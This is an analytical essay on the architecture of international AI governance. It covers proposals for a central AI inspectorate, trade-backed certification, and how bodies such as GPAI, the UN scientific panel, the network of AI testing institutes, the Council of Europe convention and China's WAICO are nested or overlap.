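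Roberts and colleagues reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear facilities. They argue that AI is too loosely defined, affects too many sectors, and lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. The last claim can be challenged for frontier models, which need large numbers of advanced chips. Roberts and colleagues themselves say that the capacity to develop AI is highly concentrated, and they describe American export controls on semiconductors. Their argument is stronger against one agency for all of AI than against an agency that covers only the largest models.

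Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) give the most enthusiastic defence of decentralisation in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution. They call consolidation premature and compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. Overlapping bodies, they argue, likewise provide backups, as well as natural experiments. They point to the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, which began in a small group and then spread through the OECD and a wider circle of governments. Brookings and its partner institute, the Centre for European Policy Studies, disclose funding from large technology companies but say it does not influence their findings.

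Redundancy helps when a failure stays local and others can learn from it. It offers less protection if one poorly supervised developer could cause harm everywhere, because the safety of the whole system then depends on its least careful member. Even a successful voluntary code does nothing about a country that stays outside it. Some of the same researchers have since put more weight on coordination. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that participants in a dialogue held by the forum behind the Brookings proposal saw problems in fragmentation without deliberate mapping and coordination.

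### The case for a central agency

Calls for a central body predate ChatGPT. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency could inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment, but would let individual countries decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea.

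The narrow mandate deals with the complaint that AI is too varied for one agency. Unlike voluntary networks, a common inspector also addresses the risk that governments will hold back from strict rules because they cannot verify that their rivals are following them.

The main difficulty is getting the powerful to accept inspection. The IAEA dates from 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Roberts and colleagues point out that governments then shared a view of the nuclear danger but have no such shared view of AI. Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions usually follows a crisis, and that at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 governments had little appetite or money for an ambitious AI body. In mid-2026 he saw signs that fears about cybersecurity, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, were changing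 this.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes a more sweeping objection. It argues that commercial AI may fit the model of a regime complex, but that strategic AI is a contest between rival blocs, which better institutional design cannot resolve. If this is right, it counts against a strong network as much as against a central agency. But the United States and the Soviet Union were strategic rivals when they backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rivalry makes agreement harder, but rivals can still strike a bargain on a danger that both recognise.

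### Certification backed by trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes a central body, the International AI Organization, that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license and supervise developers, and the organisation would check whether each country's oversight met international standards. To enforce those standards, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Certification could require a country to apply both measures. The models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering. The scheme would exclude military AI.

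The proposal's link between safety and trade is partly substantive and partly tactical. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a restriction would reduce risk even if it never changed the other government's policy. Chip controls would, since chips are an input to the dangerous activity. So would a ban on an unsafe AI product, because it protects the importing country's own users. A ban on an ordinary car because an uncertified model helped design it mostly would not, unless the model's work made the car unsafe. That ban's main purpose would be to pressure the government that failed to regulate the developer.

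Aggarwal's definition depends on what the parties believe, so certified and uncertified governments could classify the same measure differently. The tactical part would weaken if a large AI power stayed outside and found other customers and chip suppliers.

World trade rules generally forbid import prohibitions, and the most-favoured-nation norm bars discrimination between WTO members. A certifying government would therefore need an exception to impose the import bans, such as those for protecting human life or national security. AI sold as an online service would fall under a separate WTO agreement with similar exceptions.

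The closest precedent is a dispute over a 1989 US law that barred shrimp imports from countries without certified measures to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted conservation as a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied the law, partly because the ban kept out shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from uncertified countries. The United States revised its rules to admit such shipments, and the Appellate Body accepted the new version in 2001.

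Certifying AI by country would invite the same complaint from a careful developer in an uncertified country. Letting that developer prove its own compliance would make the scheme easier to defend, but would reduce the pressure on the developer's government. Standards from an organisation open to all WTO members would also help, because WTO rules favour international standards. Failing that, the participants could seek a waiver, as the European Coal and Steel Community did under the GATT. WTO members normally grant waivers by consensus, so an uncertified member could block one.

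The AI organisation could thus be parallel to the WTO when setting safety standards, while the trade measures enforcing them would be nested under WTO rules. That nesting has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals. A government that loses a case over its import ban can now stall the ruling by appealing, because the appeal cannot be heard.

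## 2024–2026: where new AI bodies have been placed

Between 2024 and 2026, governments created or reorganised several international AI arrangements, including a partnership inside the OECD, a panel and a forum inside the UN, a network with no parent organisation, a European treaty that overlaps with an EU law, and a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai. These are all smaller than the kind of international AI inspectorate that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023, which no government has yet founded.

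### A partnership moves into the OECD

The panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018 became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), launched in June 2020 by 14 countries and the EU. The United States, which had blocked the idea in the G7, joined partly to counter China's influence. Guey and colleagues note that the founding statement tied GPAI's work to human rights and shared democratic values. At first, the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat in Paris but did not govern the partnership, which had its own council, its own members and expert centres in Paris and Montreal.

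In July 2024 the members of GPAI and the OECD agreed in New Delhi to combine GPAI with the OECD's AI work. Most GPAI members also belonged to the OECD, and two sets of experts were studying similar questions. The combined partnership had 44 members, including six from outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, which take part as equals. It is based on the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, so GPAI is now also nested in Aggarwal's sense, but loosely, because the recommendation is not legally binding.

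### A panel and a dialogue inside the UN

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, argued for placing new AI bodies inside the UN. It examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, most of them in the global South, took part in none. The advisory body argued that the UN, with its universal membership, could include the countries left out. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small coordinating office in the Secretariat. It also considered an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers but did not recommend one at that stage.

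In September 2024, governments agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly set their terms in August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 members summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities without prescribing policy. The dialogue brings governments and other participants together once a year and first met in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI.

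The two bodies are firmly nested in procedure, since the Assembly wrote their mandates, appoints the panel and can change the terms, but the panel reaches its own scientific conclusions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, objects that neither body can produce binding rules and that no UN treaty on AI is under discussion. The lack of binding power may also explain why governments could agree on the two bodies, since a state gives up little by accepting a report or attending a meeting. Even so, the United States opposed the panel's appointment.

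### A network without a parent

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. In November 2024 the institutes or equivalent offices of nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members have run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same result on the same model, for example when it works in several languages. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

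The network is not nested in either sense, since no larger organisation houses it or sets its rules. Each institute answers to its own government. The founders probably valued speed and control, since this arrangement lets technical agencies choose their partners and work together without a treaty. The network overlaps with the UN panel on the science of AI risk and shares many members with GPAI. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is also a member, so a test method that the network's members recommend could become part of a regulator's work in Europe.

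### A European convention beside the AI Act

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* for signature in September 2024. The Council's members negotiated the treaty with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and others. The treaty requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the treaty's obligations directly or take different measures towards the same end. The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, instead bans some uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on companies, backed by fines.

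The European Commission negotiated for the EU and wanted a text compatible with the AI Act. Under Article 27 of the convention, EU members apply EU rules among themselves, as long as this respects the convention's object and purpose. The article resembles the savings clauses that Raustiala and Victor described. Within EU law, however, an international agreement that the EU has concluded ranks above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. Which text takes priority therefore depends on whether the question arises between governments under the convention or before an EU court.

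The convention and the AI Act overlap, and there is a partial rule for settling conflicts between them. The EU intends to carry out the convention mainly through the AI Act, so serious conflicts should be rare. In 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention, but Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that no signatory had ratified it.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of the month. In November, China's Foreign Ministry put the number of founding members at 38 and announced that China was taking the lead in ratifying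 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so WAICO did not yet legally exist at that point.

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its planned work includes training, joint research, open-source AI and matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers. The agreement limits it to civilian AI. Any state may apply to join, and a Council of all members approves applications and sets contributions. The Council decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. With Council approval, WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals.

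WAICO is better classified as an independent body that overlaps with the UN Dialogue and GPAI than as one nested in the UN, because the UN does not control its rules, members or budget. Two phrases in its founding agreement could suggest nesting. China's Foreign Ministry, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Magliveras lists among its functions "convergence" with the UN process, which is a weaker commitment than conformity.

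Observers disagree about what China wants from WAICO. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, collects expert comments on the subject. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as part of a strategy to build "parallel institutions" under Beijing's leadership. He uses "parallel" to mean rival, whereas Aggarwal used it to mean a division of labour. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it could also give China a lasting group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

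If Blablová is right, WAICO links access to technology to diplomatic support. The link is substantive for governments that believe they cannot govern AI well without the skills to build and test it. It is tactical if members trade their votes for cheap models and training. Under Aggarwal's scheme, such a bargain would probably weaken once another supplier made a better offer.

### The five placements compared

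The table applies the working test to each case. Neither Aggarwal nor the founders of these bodies made the classifications.

| Case | Whose rules prevail? | Who settles conflicts? | Who controls membership and budget? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | The OECD recommendation is the shared basis | Member governments, by agreement | Members of the joint partnership, with an OECD secretariat | Loosely nested in the OECD |
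| UN panel and Dialogue | The General Assembly's | The General Assembly | The Assembly appoints the panel; the UN supports both bodies | Nested in the UN |
| Network of testing institutes | Each member's own | Nobody | Participating governments | Independent; overlaps with the UN panel and GPAI |
| Council of Europe convention and AI Act | EU rules among EU members, within the convention's purpose | The convention's parties; EU courts for EU law | The convention's parties for the treaty; the EU for the Act | Overlapping, with a partial priority rule |
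| WAICO | Its own agreement's, within the UN Charter | WAICO's Council | WAICO's Council | Independent; overlaps with the UN Dialogue and GPAI |

No case is a clear example of Aggarwal's parallel institutions, such as the IMF and the GATT, which had different jobs that supported each other. Most of these bodies discuss the same subject with different groups of states, which fits the weak division of functions that Geith and colleagues found across the field. Their survey shows how institutions relate to one another but does not compare the values behind them, and it ended before the newest bodies appeared.

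### Mapping what the bodies stand for

Guey and colleagues tried to fill both gaps in June 2026, a month before governments founded WAICO. They chose 15 prominent institutions and documents, including all five cases here, and used public texts to record who may join, how formal each one is and what it emphasises. Each emphasis received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated an index of orientation:

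(sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies scored highest, at +2. The UN bodies scored 0, GPAI and the network of institutes −1, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the AI Act −2. Only WAICO and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 declaration, combined a high score with membership open to every state. Guey and colleagues concluded that a second centre of AI governance was forming around sovereignty and development.

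The index is tilted towards sovereignty and development because it adds three themes and subtracts two, so a document that fully stressed all five would score +1. The researchers scored the documents using their own judgement and did not formally check whether other coders would agree. The study also compares a brief Chinese proposal with negotiated legal texts. An independent recoding would be valuable because four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the study finds a distinctive role for a flagship Chinese project, though their affiliation does not make the scores wrong.

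The study predicted that WAICO's members would come mainly from developing countries, that it would have no political test for entry, and that its membership would overlap little with GPAI's. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 signatories, none of which belongs to the OECD. The agreement contains no test of values. Three signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, also belong to GPAI, which Serbia has chaired. The predictions have held so far, but they were easy to make because China had already advertised an organisation open to all and devoted to development.

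India is missing from the list, although it belongs to BRICS and was a founding member of GPAI. Its absence weakens the idea of a single pole for the global South. Some signatories also take part in other arrangements. Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe convention.

Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as competitive regime creation. The term comes from Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, who in 2014 described how dissatisfied states set up a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one. WAICO partly fits, in that it offers a place to governments that the Western clubs leave out. But challenging existing rules requires alternative rules, and WAICO has not yet produced any. Guey and colleagues themselves find that the evidence best fits a role coordinating developing countries. In that role, members would agree on positions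 in Shanghai and take them to the UN. WAICO would then be both a competitor of GPAI and a caucus within UN debates.

### Do the bodies with the highest stakes stand apart?

Under Aggarwal's salience condition, we would expect issues that matter less than the broader arrangement to be nested within it, and the issues that matter most to have independent institutions. The placement of new AI bodies partly fits this pattern. GPAI, a forum for experts and policy advice, moved into the OECD. The network that tests the most capable models stayed outside both the OECD and the UN, as did WAICO, which matters to China's standing as an AI power.

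The fit is poor. Governments are supposed to keep an important institution separate to protect it, but the network has no treaty, and any member can leave at any time. WAICO has a more elaborate legal structure, but it mainly plans to provide training and share technology, not control dangerous systems. The AI Act has the strongest powers of the five cases, but it is firmly nested in the EU's legal order. Arguing that the EU as a whole matters even more to its members than AI does would be the same after-the-fact defence that makes the condition hard to test for textiles.

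Military AI is a harder case for the condition. Its stakes are among the highest, yet the UN bodies, WAICO, the convention and the AI Act all exclude it or leave defence uses aside. The General Assembly has passed separate resolutions on military AI, but governments have not created a strong institution for it, either nested or independent. Very high salience may lead states to avoid building an institution at all, an outcome that Aggarwal's choice between nested and parallel institutions does not cover.

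Rivalry between the United States and China explains much of what salience does not. Each country has helped found a body without the other, where the other has no veto. American policy also limits the role the UN can take on in AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. That position is compatible with a loose network of national institutes but not with an international inspectorate.

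Rivalry does not explain everything either. It had little to do with the duplicated work that brought GPAI and the OECD together, or with the division of labour between the Council of Europe and the EU. Another explanation is ease, since officials can set up a network quickly, while a treaty needs signatures and ratifications. A joint American and Chinese body on a narrow danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, would help distinguish between these explanations. If the two governments gave it independent rules and a secure budget, salience would look more important than rivalry. If they kept founding bodies only with their own partners, rivalry would remain the simpler explanation.

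### Connections without a common parent

Some governments and companies have tried to cooperate without settling which institution comes first. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is a declaration rather than an institution, so the working test has nothing to classify until the signatories create a body to carry out the declaration.

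The draft report *Decoding AI Governance* offers a way to trace such links. Tanner and colleagues describe it in their account of the Brookings forum's April 2026 dialogue. The draft calls a text that others build on an "anchor" and a text that connects to it a "hook". The reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct, for example, is an anchor for tools that manage AI risk and a hook when a company uses it in connection with the AI Act's transparency duties. The draft argues that good connections can keep the system coherent even if its rules never become the same.

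The method can reveal duplicated work, such as a small company preparing two sets of documents when one would satisfy both frameworks. But a hook records that texts are connected but not which one prevails if they conflict, so it cannot replace the first question of the working test. Participants in the dialogue warned that calling too many texts anchors would make the label useless. They saw the OECD's AI principles and definition as among the closest to a universal anchor, but none of WAICO's first 37 signatories is an OECD member.

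On 23 November 2026, António Guterres called for a more central arrangement, urging countries to develop within twelve months a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly could adopt such a framework by vote, as it did with the scientific panel, but its resolution would not bind the United States or China. Giving inspectors a legal right to enter AI companies' premises would require the consent of the governments concerned, most likely through a treaty.
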